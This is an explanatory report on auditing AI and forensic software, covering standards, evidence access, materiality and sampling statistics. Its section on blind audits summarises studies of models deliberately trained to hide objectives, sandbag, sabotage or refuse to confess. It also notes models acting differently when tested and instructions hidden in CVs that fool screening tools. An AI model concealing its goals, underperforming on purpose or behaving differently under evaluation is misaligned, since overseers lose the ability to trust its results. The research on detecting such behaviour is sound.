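Probabilistic genotyping software helps forensic laboratories interpret DNA samples, especially mixtures from several people. An analyst enters data from the sample, a suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software returns a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed with how probable it is if the suspect did not. Before a laboratory uses the software in real cases, it must run its own validation study. The study is supposed to establish which kinds of sample the software handles reliably, and US courts have excluded results from samples outside that range. Jin and colleagues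 treat these validation studies as audits.

In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these studies. The board followed a national standards institute's rules on openness, balance and consensus, so an accountant would probably treat ASB 018 as an established criterion.

Jin and colleagues collected the five validation reports in the only central public repository they knew of. All five concerned versions of one program, STRmix, and came from laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. The team broke the standard into its individual requirements, gave each ambiguous one its most permissive reading, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five reports could pass on that reading. But the team found gaps at all five stages of the audit when it compared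 the reports with the aims it had inferred from the standard and its official factsheet.

| Stage | The standard's aim | What laboratories did | Wording that allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software and its user together, on realistic samples | Often tested the software alone, on convenient samples | The definition of the system omits the analyst |
| Expectations | Decide in advance what performance is acceptable | Used words such as "high", "close" and "intuitive" | A definition mentions "predetermined specifications", but no requirement tells laboratories to write any |
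| Measurement | Measure performance on varied samples, and on enough of them | Tested accuracy only on DNA from one person, and did not justify sample sizes | Laboratories must do "sufficient" studies, with no test of sufficiency |
| Judgement | Identify unacceptable results and restrict the software's use | Described errors as "not unexpected" and set no restrictions by sample type | "Limitations" has no definition, and laboratories need not state any |
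| Communication | Let outsiders check and repeat the work | Described samples vaguely and left out data | The passage on outside scrutiny is not mandatory |

Leaving out the analyst matters because analysts often misjudge the number of contributors. In one of the New York studies, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several of those samples produced false negatives, results that wrongly pointed away from a real contributor. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case, so their results don't measure how well the software and an analyst perform together.

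The standard separates two requirements that belong together. One requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and other measures of performance, and the other requires them to evaluate what users enter. A laboratory can satisfy both by measuring performance with perfect inputs, then changing the inputs in a separate experiment and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. Neither test measures how often an analyst's mistake leads to a wrong answer.

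The reports also show why a laboratory has to set its expectations before testing. In the Maryland laboratory's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate reached 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". It had never specified what it expected, so no result could have counted as a failure. A defence lawyer might have objected to the false positive rate, and a prosecutor to the false negative rate. Sample sizes also varied between laboratories. To test whether repeated runs gave consistent results, Maryland used one sample with four contributors, and New York used eight samples with two to five contributors each.

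When the software made mistakes, laboratories tended to explain them away. One New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Another predicted that a trained analyst would notice such errors and correct them, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts could. The Colorado report advised caution. Two of the studies showed signs that the software's developers had done some or all of the work, which the standard did not clearly forbid.

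ASB 018 can't have caused the weaknesses in most of the study's five reports, because three predate the standard and a fourth doesn't mention it. Only Maryland claimed to comply. A strict accreditor might also reject reports that a permissive reader would pass. The five reports are probably a small share of those that exist, since STRmix's creators count 91 US laboratories among its users. Still, the timing supports the criticism that the standard demanded little that was new, if laboratories could meet it with studies they had already finished.

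Jin and colleagues recommend that drafters state what they want each stage of an audit to achieve, then check whether a company could meet every requirement without achieving it. Drafters should specify who does what, the minimum work required, and any steps that later requirements depend on. They should be wary of fitting a standard to what its users already do, because flexibility that makes a standard easy to adopt can also make it ineffective. They should also involve people with a reason to be critical, such as defence lawyers, as well as the laboratories.

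The same advice would improve criteria for the hiring tool. Suppose the first draft reads: "The vendor shall consider the effect of career breaks on scores." The vendor could comply by discussing career breaks for five minutes and keeping the minutes. A better version might read:

> Before each release, the vendor lists the types of job it sells the tool for. For each type, an independent auditor picks 200 real CVs at random, adds a two-year career break to a copy of each, and scores both versions. If the break lowers the average score by more than two points out of 100, the vendor does not offer the release for that type of job until it has fixed the problem and the auditor has repeated the test.

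The list is the preliminary step, the 200 CVs are the minimum work, and each task is assigned to a particular party. The two-point limit is still a value judgement, but anyone can now see and dispute it.

### Who should write the criteria?

Legislators have the best claim to settle the value judgements, because voters can remove them and because they can make the criteria binding. But they are also exposed to lobbying. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research on how industry pressure shaped Local Law 144's definition of a covered tool and the law's lack of attention to characteristics such as disability, pregnancy and age.

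Standards bodies usually know more about measurement, and the EU relies on them to write the harmonised standards that support its AI Act. The risk, as with ASB 018, is that the organisations that will have to follow a standard are in a good position to keep it close to what they already do.

Auditors know what they can verify, and some have already written criteria where the law leaves gaps, as the criterion audit's designers did for governance and risk. But an auditor who sets demanding criteria may lose clients.

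Developers understand their systems best, but they also have the most obvious conflict of interest, since they can choose tests their systems already pass. Their influence can also be indirect. Jin and colleagues attribute some of the similarities between the five DNA reports to a reporting template from STRmix's developers.

Probably none of the four should do the whole job. For hiring tools, legislators could sensibly choose the protected groups and the kind of fairness, and a standards body could define the measurements. Auditors could then check that the definitions work in practice. Developers would supply technical information but have no veto. Applicants' representatives should take part throughout, because they have the most reason to notice what a criterion leaves out.

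Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, think the more urgent need is for an institution that keeps criteria up to date. They argue that the current rush to write AI audit standards is actively harmful, because it produces many inconsistent documents that companies ignore and that soon become obsolete. They give four reasons why a fixed standard ages badly:

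- Developers keep changing their products. ChatGPT acquired a new underlying model, image input and image generation in less than a year.
- Larger models can develop abilities that nobody predicted.
- People find new ways to use a model. Early in 2023, programs such as AutoGPT linked several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-3.5 had not anticipated.
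- Other technology changes around the model. One that poses no biological risk today might pose one later, when better tools for designing organisms exist.

Manheim and colleagues therefore propose an AI Audit Standards Board that would develop and keep revising audit methods. The board would examine how companies develop and monitor their systems as well as the finished products, promote a culture of safety, and give a continuing role to the people whom AI affects. Manheim and colleagues point to financial accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where independent bodies maintain the standards. They also cite medicines regulation as a warning, because national rules conflict and companies can gain too much influence over the regulator.

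The argument is stronger for some criteria than for others. A test for dangerous abilities in a frontier model could be out of date within months. A selection rate stays useful much longer, because it measures what happened to applicants and can be applied whichever model the vendor used. For the hiring tool, the greater risk may be that a measure stays in use too long.

That danger is the main objection to setting standards early, and a board would not remove it. Legislators and companies would expect the board to publish something soon, while researchers still know little about which measures work. Vendors would then collect data, write contracts and design products around the board's first choices, and would resist later changes. The four-fifths rule shows how this can happen. The federal agency that uses it calls it "merely a rule of thumb", yet it has shaped how people audit hiring algorithms,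 and vendors have a strong incentive to aim for its 0.80 cut-off. As Wright and colleagues note, researchers have long known that a measure becomes less reliable the more people use it to make decisions, especially near a cut-off.

ASB 018 also complicates the case for the proposal, because a permanent standards board with an open process wrote it, and having such a board was evidently not enough.

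If a standards board set no standards, companies would choose their own measures, which could also be bad, and a buyer would have no way to compare two vendors. The board could limit the harm from bad measures in its standards by giving each criterion an expiry date and asking critics to find the least a company could do and still comply. When it replaced a measure, it could require companies to report the old and new figures side by side for a year or two, so that readers could still follow the trend.

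It also makes sense to standardise disclosure before pass marks. Rules that require vendors to report missing data, explain who counts as selected and show results at the cut-off recruiters actually use would be easy to drop if they proved unhelpful. A pass mark needs more caution, because vendors will start designing for it as soon as it is published.

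## Obtaining evidence: access to models, records and people

The draft criterion on career breaks requires an auditor to score 200 real CVs with each new release. The employer has the CVs, but the vendor controls the releases, and the language model they use runs on its developer's computers. An auditor may therefore be unable to apply a criterion even when it is precise.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for a particular input, and lets the auditor train the model further. Grey-box access gives the auditor some of this internal information. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how a company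 built and uses the system, such as code, training data, documents and the results of its own tests.

Each kind of evidence supports some claims about the CV-screening tool and not others:

| Evidence | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the system | The tool gave these CVs lower scores when they included a career break | The tool never penalises foreign qualifications |
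| Weights and activations | The model represents an applicant's sex internally when it reads a CV | Recruiters contact too few women |
| Training data | The data included few CVs from nurses who trained abroad | The finished model scores those nurses badly |
| Logs | Release 4.1 gave this applicant 62 points on 3 March | The applicant deserved 62 points |
| Design and governance documents | The vendor decided to reward unbroken employment | Staff carried out the decision |
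| Interviews | Recruiters believe they read every CV above the cut-off | Recruiters do read every CV above the cut-off |

The auditor usually needs to combine evidence from models, records and people. If a recruiter mentions that the tool seems to give lower scores to applicants with foreign nursing diplomas, the auditor can check the logs for this pattern, test pairs of CVs that differ only in the diploma to see whether it causes the lower scores, and read the vendor's instructions to find out why.

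People may undervalue interviews more often than any other kind of evidence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors primarily need people. His claim is overstated for a selection rate, which an auditor can calculate from records alone, but it is more convincing for questions about causes, because a vendor's engineer can point the auditor to the relevant pages.

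### The argument against relying on queries

At the start of 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading models could mostly only query them. Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why query access alone is too weak for a rigorous audit.

An auditor who can only query a system can't try every input. If a CV-screening tool used only 20 yes-or-no features, such as a career break or a foreign degree, there would be 1,048,576 combinations, and a test of 1,000 CVs would cover less than 0.1% of them. An auditor who picks CVs at random can still estimate how the tool treats ordinary applicants, but will probably miss a fault that depends on a rare combination. An auditor with access to the model's weights can search for failures by calculating which small changes to an input would move the output most. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this works less well on text than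 on images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, and that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive with attacks that use the weights.

The auditor can also learn little from queries about causes, such as whether a penalty for career breaks comes from the model, the vendor's instructions or a filter that runs afterwards. Asking the tool to explain its score doesn't help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match how the models reached their answers. And a vendor that knows the queries in advance can tune the tool to pass.

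Internal evidence might support the claim that a model does not use a piece of information, which queries never could. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier that reads the model's activations can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to their politics. An auditor of the CV-screening tool could remove names from CVs and test whether a classifier can still recover the applicant's sex from the tool's activations. But the classifier may fail because it is a poor classifier, and success proves only that the information is present, not that it affects the score.

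*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the system, because queries provide concrete evidence about that specific system, work regardless of its internals, and are easy to repeat. It also argues that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, since a vendor could give the auditor a different configuration from the one its customers use.

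The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether the tool marks down career breaks, an auditor mainly needs to query it. To find out how many women the employer contacted last year, the auditor needs the employer's records, and the model's weights would not help. The argument for internal access is strongest when the claim is that a model lacks some dangerous ability or hidden tendency, because querying the model and finding nothing is weak evidence of absence.

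### Secrecy, security and ways to give access

Companies can object to giving auditors direct access because of the risk of leaks. Leaked model weights could help competitors as well as criminals. The CV vendor's scoring instructions may be its main trade secret, and a competitor could copy them quickly. Google made a weaker objection in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

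These are good reasons to control access, but they don't by themselves justify refusing it, because companies have several ways to let an auditor examine something without handing it over:

- **Remote analysis.** The auditor writes a program, the developer runs it on its own servers, and only the results leave. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. The auditor can first develop the program on a mock version of the model and data.
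- **On-site inspection.** The auditor works with the real model in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar with more than 300 inspectors, who visit nuclear facilities in person.
- **Legal duties.** Confidentiality clauses, training and penalties bind the auditor, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues think these could bring the risk of leaks down to about the level that a developer's own employees pose, and note that competitors regularly try to recruit those employees.
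- **AI summaries.** Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly.

Each option has a drawback. Some results of a remote analysis could be used to reconstruct the model's weights, so the developer needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone else has to decide whether the objection is fair. Casper and colleagues regard remote access that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem. AI summaries may be the weakest option, because if the developer's own model writes them, the auditor is relying on the company under audit to choose what matters. The auditor could at least compare a few summaries with the originals on site.

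Auditors who worked alongside a company's staff would have the access to people that Chiodo wants. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that auditors who share an office and a social life with the staff would find it hard to criticise them. Rotating auditors might reduce this problem, though each new one would have to learn how the company works from scratch.

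Brundage and colleagues would match access to the audit's scope and the level of assurance its users want. This also makes sense in the CV vendor's case, because the vendor will find it harder to refuse an auditor who asks only for what the conclusion requires.

### Blind audits of models with hidden behaviour

Researchers have begun to test how much access helps auditors by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it. In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise in which four human teams with different access investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it might add a film recommendation to an unrelated answer because reward models supposedly scored such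 recommendations highly. Three of the four teams found the objective, which shows that an audit can uncover a fault that a model conceals. However, four teams and one model are too few to separate the effect of access from that of the teams' skill.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model that anyone can download. Simple query methods failed to expose its objective. When the team looked inside the model, they found a pattern of activity that appeared whenever the model exploited one of the biases. They did not run an audit using this pattern, so nobody knows whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

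Two later exercises had very different results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, auditors had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. They classified one of the five correctly, and two after the organisers also let them train the models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one Anthropic researcher with an automated auditing agent classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. The second exercise was much easier because nobody had trained its saboteurs to hide their actions.

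In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger scale. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right, which is a lower standard than an auditor must meet when signing a single conclusion.

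| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote varied passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that got the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that supplied the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

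The three best tools all worked through queries. Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but lowered it on models with stronger training against confession. The honesty adjustment did harm partly because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

This is evidence that more access does not always lead to a better audit. But it gives a vendor little reason to offer only a chat window, because the best tools needed control over the raw text that the model continues, which an ordinary customer may not have. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often used its tools badly. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have made the target continue plain text without a helper, it never did. A skilled person might get more out of the internal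 tools. The planted behaviours came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by itself. None of these exercises measured what auditors gain from interviews or governance records.

### Auditability: building a system that somebody can audit

Access is of little use if the evidence doesn't exist. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the features of an AI system, and of the processes around it, that make an independent audit possible. They distinguish it from transparency, which means that information about the system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. A vendor could keep its model secret and still be auditable if it saved every score, version and instruction for an auditor to inspect. If it kept no record of which release scored which applicant, an audit could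 be impossible even if the model were published.

Documentation comes first. The vendor should record what the tool is for, what it should not be used for, which tests it failed and why the vendor released it despite those failures. Staff need to write this down at the time, because an explanation they write for the auditor a year later may be shaped more by the audit than by what they remember. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional.

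Data is traceable if an auditor can follow it back to its sources through every change. Suppose the vendor deleted all CVs shorter than a page from its test data because they looked incomplete. A record of the deletion would let the auditor notice that it removed most school leavers' CVs, and ask how the tool scores school leavers.

The auditor also needs logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. A common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later changes the score in entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do those of any later entries. The vendor could recalculate them all, so it should send the latest fingerprint to the employer every day. The auditor can then compare the vendor's log with the employer's copies. This method can't detect an entry that was false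 when written or one that the vendor never made. To find missing entries, the auditor should also check that the log contains a score for every applicant in the employer's own records.

A vendor can't easily add logs after the fact, so an employer that wants an audit of next year's recruitment has to ask for them before the year begins. The employer also needs a lawful basis for keeping applicants' data until the audit, and should limit who can read it.

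### From a test result to audit evidence

An auditor has to decide what a test result is evidence of. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an audit of robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change, should cover. A robustness test is only one source of evidence for such an audit.

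The team drew 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them, then added a 44th, on outside suppliers, after two respondents pointed out the gap. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but this is modest support because few people would disagree that auditors should check the quality of their data, and 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. The team has not yet tried the requirements in a real audit, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as proof of what works.

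Under these requirements, a claim should name the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the pass mark. For the CV-screening tool, it might read:

> In release 4.2, as this employer has configured it, rewording a CV without changing its facts changes the shortlisting decision for no more than 2% of applicants.

Suppose the vendor offers as evidence a test in which its staff added typing errors to 500 CVs and scores changed by an average of 0.8 points out of 100. The auditor can ask three questions about the test.

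A test has construct validity if it measures the property in the claim. If the claim is that rewording a CV does not change the tool's decision, adding typing errors does not test it, and neither does measuring changes in score. With a cut-off of 70, an applicant whose score drops from 70.5 to 69.7 loses the chance of an interview, while one who drops from 95 to 85 keeps it. If the auditor rewords 500 CVs and 30 of the decisions change, the tool fails the claim because 6% of its decisions changed, even if the average score hardly moves.

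A test has ecological validity if it matches real use. The vendor may have tested the tool on neatly typed CVs from office workers, while the employer receives scanned CVs from nurses. Owotogbe and colleagues want the audit to state the system's intended use, its operating conditions and the uses that fall outside the assessment. The auditor should also confirm that the test account runs the same tool as the recruiters' accounts, for instance by rescoring a batch of last year's CVs and comparing the results with the logged scores, allowing for some random variation.

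Rewording CVs is not an adequate test for this audit, because the board is worried about discrimination. Even if rewording changed only 1% of decisions, the board would not know whether the affected applicants were mostly people writing in a second language, or whether the tool favours men however they write. The auditor would need results for each group, and enough CVs to make those results reliable. This example supports the argument by Brundage and colleagues that auditors should be free to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company has selected.

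Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The nonprofit lab Transluce found in August 2026 that frontier models' behaviour varied with who they believed was asking, though the effects were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the lab, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

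### An evidence request for the CV-screening tool

The employer can order an audit of its own recruitment, but it can make the vendor or the model's developer cooperate only if a contract or law gives it that power. The auditor's request should therefore include a fallback for each item. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly want an audit to identify restrictions on access, any permitted alternative sources, and the effect on the conclusion.

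| Item | Who holds it | Fallback if they refuse or can't supply it | What the auditor may then be unable to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of all 10,000 applicants and of whom recruiters contacted | Employer | Rebuild a random sample from emails and call records | The exact selection rates |
| A log of every score, with the release, instructions and model version | Vendor | Use scores the employer has exported, with the vendor's dated release notes | Which release caused a difference |
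| Test accounts for releases 4.1 and 4.2 with the employer's settings | Vendor | Put test CVs through the employer's live account | How 4.1 behaved, if the vendor has withdrawn it |
| The scoring instructions and a history of changes to them | Vendor | Read them on the vendor's screen without taking a copy, or rely on pairs of CVs | Why the tool penalises something |
| Every bias test since October 2025, including failures | Vendor | Interview the staff who ran the tests, and repeat the most important ones | Whether the vendor knew about a fault |
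| The date of every change to the underlying model | Developer | Score the same 50 CVs each week and look for sudden shifts | Whether the model changed before the weekly tests began |
| The developer's own tests for bias in hiring | Developer | Use its public documentation and test the vendor's application | Whether a fault began in the model |
| Private interviews with recruiters, engineers and complaints staff | Employer and vendor | Watch recruiters at work and send the engineers written questions | How far practice differs from the written procedure |

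Test CVs in a live account are useful because the tool processes them exactly like real ones. But the employer has to keep them out of the selection figures and make sure that nobody rejects a real applicant to make room for an invented one.

The request leaves out the model's weights and training data because the scope excludes model training and the auditor can use queries to test for penalties for career breaks or foreign qualifications. If those tests reveal a penalty the vendor can't explain, the auditor could ask the developer to run a specific analysis on its own servers.

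The employer will probably get more of these items if it asks before it renews the licence. The new contract could require the vendor to keep the logs, allow testing, and pass requests on to the developer. The auditor should record any refusal and the reason for it. A refusal doesn't prove that a company has something to hide, since it may have promised confidentiality to others. Most of the missing items would only narrow the conclusion, but without at least a reliable sample of the employer's records, the auditor has no basis for a conclusion on selection rates and should decline to give one.

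## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Even if all three companies hand over everything on the list, the auditor still has to decide when to stop testing. The decision depends on how large an error has to be to matter to the report's readers, and on how sure they need to be that the auditor would have found it.

### How large an error matters

A company that overstates its annual sales by $500 has made an error, but no sensible investor would act on it. Accountants call an error material if it could reasonably influence a decision that users base on the information. The IAASB lets auditors assume that these users know the field reasonably well, read with some care and accept that measurements are uncertain.

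When judging whether an error is material, the auditor considers its size, how many people it affects, whether it breaks a law and whether somebody made it on purpose. An impact ratio of 0.79 reported as 0.80 is a tiny error, but it is probably material if the pass mark is 0.80. Several small errors can also be material together, so the auditor may plan the tests to catch errors smaller than the material amount.

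The concept is harder to apply to a claim about the probability of harm. Suppose the vendor states that its application misreads 1% of CVs. At that rate, it would misread about 100 of 10,000 applicants' CVs, so an auditor who finds one misread CV has not found a misstatement. Any misstatement is the gap between 1% and the true rate, which the auditor can only estimate from a sample.

Whether the gap is material depends on how it affects people. If the true rate is 2%, the tool misreads about 100 more applicants than the board expects. The board might tolerate that if recruiters catch most of the mistakes, but not if nearly all the extra mistakes affect nurses who trained abroad. When the harm is severe, even a tiny gap can matter. Suppose a developer estimates that its model gives dangerous help in one in a million requests, but the true rate is one in 100,000. The gap is less than a thousandth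 of a percentage point, but over 100 million such requests it means 1,000 incidents instead of 100. It therefore makes more sense to define materiality by the number and severity of incidents than by percentage points.

Somebody also has to define what counts as an incident, because an auditor can't say whether a rate is materially wrong if two competent people would count different events. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule as well as the model, so a stricter rule raises the rate even if the model hasn't changed. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, complain that much work on AI safety still proceeds as if "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

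EU law already uses materiality in audits of large online platforms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) defines a materiality threshold as the point beyond which errors would reasonably affect the audit's findings, conclusions and opinions. This is easier to apply than the accountants' test, because auditors know their own conclusions better than they know their readers' decisions. But it doesn't consider who would be misled, which may be the most important question for the CV-screening tool.

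### What reasonable and limited assurance promise

Auditors can't remove all risk of a wrong conclusion, so the accounting profession offers two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only whether anything suggested a material problem. For the CV-screening audit, the two conclusions might read:

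An auditor giving reasonable assurance might write, "In our opinion, the employer has complied, in all material respects, with the criterion on selection rates." An auditor giving limited assurance might write, "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the employer has failed, in any material respect, to meet the criterion on selection rates."

Suppose women's selection rate fell sharply in one quarter. For limited assurance, it may be enough to ask the recruitment department why and consider whether the answer fits the other known facts. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably trace a sample of that quarter's applicants through the original emails and call records. The auditor can't ignore a warning sign at either level. In an IAASB example, the criteria permit an error rate of 10% and a test finds 9%, so the auditor may need to do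 more work even for limited assurance. If that test covered 100 items, the true error rate could still be about 15%.

Materiality is the same at both levels of assurance, because the users' needs don't change with the amount of work the auditor does. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level are also unsuitable for the other, so if there is no suitable criterion for "finds the best candidates", a vendor can't solve that by asking for limited assurance.

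According to the IAASB, auditors ordinarily can't quantify the level of assurance, though it is easy to misread the wording for limited assurance as a weaker form of approval, with perhaps 70% confidence where reasonable assurance has 95%. Limited assurance can fall anywhere from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance. An auditor who barely looked could truthfully report that nothing came up, so the rules require enough work to clearly increase users' confidence.

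### What a clean run of tests proves

Elementary statistics partly answers Brown's question of how many outputs make an adequate sample. Suppose a tool fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of failing another. The tool passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tool that fails 1% of the time would pass 100 tests in a row with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Passing 100 tests in a row is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

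To exclude a failure rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough clean tests that such a tool would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

For small failure rates, the number of tests needed, *n*, is roughly 3 divided by *p*, the rate the auditor wants to exclude. This rule applies only if no test fails. If one does, the auditor needs a larger sample. Excluding a rate of 1% with one failure allowed takes 473 tests, and the auditor should decide to allow that failure before testing starts.

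Financial auditors already reason this way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. In an example from its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% deviation rate finds no deviations in 60 items and may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. Under the same standard, auditors testing a company's controls ordinarily count any sampled item they can't examine as a deviation. AI auditors would do well to copy this rule, because otherwise a vendor could improve its record by leaving out the CVs that made its software crash.

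*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows why a clean result should be reported with an upper limit on the error rate. In one experiment, a procedure for evaluating AI raised no false alarms on 20 components where there was nothing to find. For a sample of that size, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 13.9%. The experimenters had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, so the result counted as "SAFETY CONFIRMED". Someone who read only that label would be unlikely to realize that a false alarm rate of one in eight still fitted the data. The paper claims only a bound for this kind of sample.

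The 95% confidence level means that the test would pass a tool with a failure rate of 1% or more at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular tool's failure rate is below 1%. It also accounts only for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, which the PCAOB calls sampling risk. The PCAOB warns that an auditor who examines every item can still choose the wrong procedure or fail to recognise an error.

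### Rare, provoked and correlated failures

The zero-failure rule assumes that the auditor draws the tests at random from the conditions the claim covers, that failures are independent, that the tool doesn't change during testing, and that the auditor recognises every failure. These assumptions may be roughly right for 299 CVs from last year's applicants, but they aren't for many safety claims.

The rule requires too many prompts when a harm is rare. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and if a model refuses all of them, the rule excludes a harm rate above 0.57%, which may be useful for common kinds of harm. For a rarer harm, Kaur compares a rate of 0.1% with a rate of 0.05%. A clean result on 520 prompts is only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so it is weak evidence for that rate. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is almost 14 times as likely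 under the lower one. Kaur calculates that for any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts is less than twice as likely under half that rate as under the full rate.

Failures that someone causes deliberately have no natural frequency for an auditor to estimate. Instructions hidden in CVs, like those in the red-team exercise by Roy and colleagues, can fool an unprotected tool. An auditor could test that tool on 299 ordinary CVs, see no failures, and correctly rule out a failure rate of 1% or more on such CVs. But once applicants learn the trick, the failure rate depends on how many of them use it. Vadlamani and colleagues make the related point that users of a deployed system change their behaviour in response to what it does.

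When failures are correlated, a sample provides less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose the auditor scores 30 CVs ten times each and finds no failures in 300 tests. If a CV that causes a failure does so every time, those 300 tests provide only as much evidence as 30, and the auditor can rule out only failure rates above 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

There is good evidence that failures cluster in this way. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that ran each prompt three times on each model, with an average failure rate of 14.4%. If failures had been spread evenly and independently, about 63% of prompt-model pairs would have passed all three times. Instead, 81.7% did, while several prompts failed every time. One model was much worse than the others, but that explains little of the gap.

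Repeating each prompt still has some value, because a single run can mislead. For one small model, *Llama 3.1 8B*, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single runs disagreed with the majority verdict over 20 runs about 7.5% of the time. Three runs reduced the disagreement to 5%. But a majority verdict is the wrong target for a serious harm, since a prompt that produces dangerous advice once in 20 runs would count as safe. A more useful measure is how many responses a given prompt can produce before the first unsafe one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) sets a lower bound on this number that should hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. It also cautions that a model's responses are not always independent.

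Better tests might solve these problems, but more tests of the same kind won't. Kaur describes an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, that result is nine times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. A passive set of prompts for a harm with a rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence either way. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and measuring real ones is difficult because it requires models already known to be safe or unsafe. One option is to use models with deliberately planted faults, like those in the blind audits, provided that real faults behave like planted ones.

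### Taking credit for a company's own controls

Auditors of accounts seldom rely on their own tests alone, because the company has usually checked its figures already. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* distinguishes three risks. Inherent risk is the chance of a material error before anyone checks for it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Auditors often combine them in a formula:

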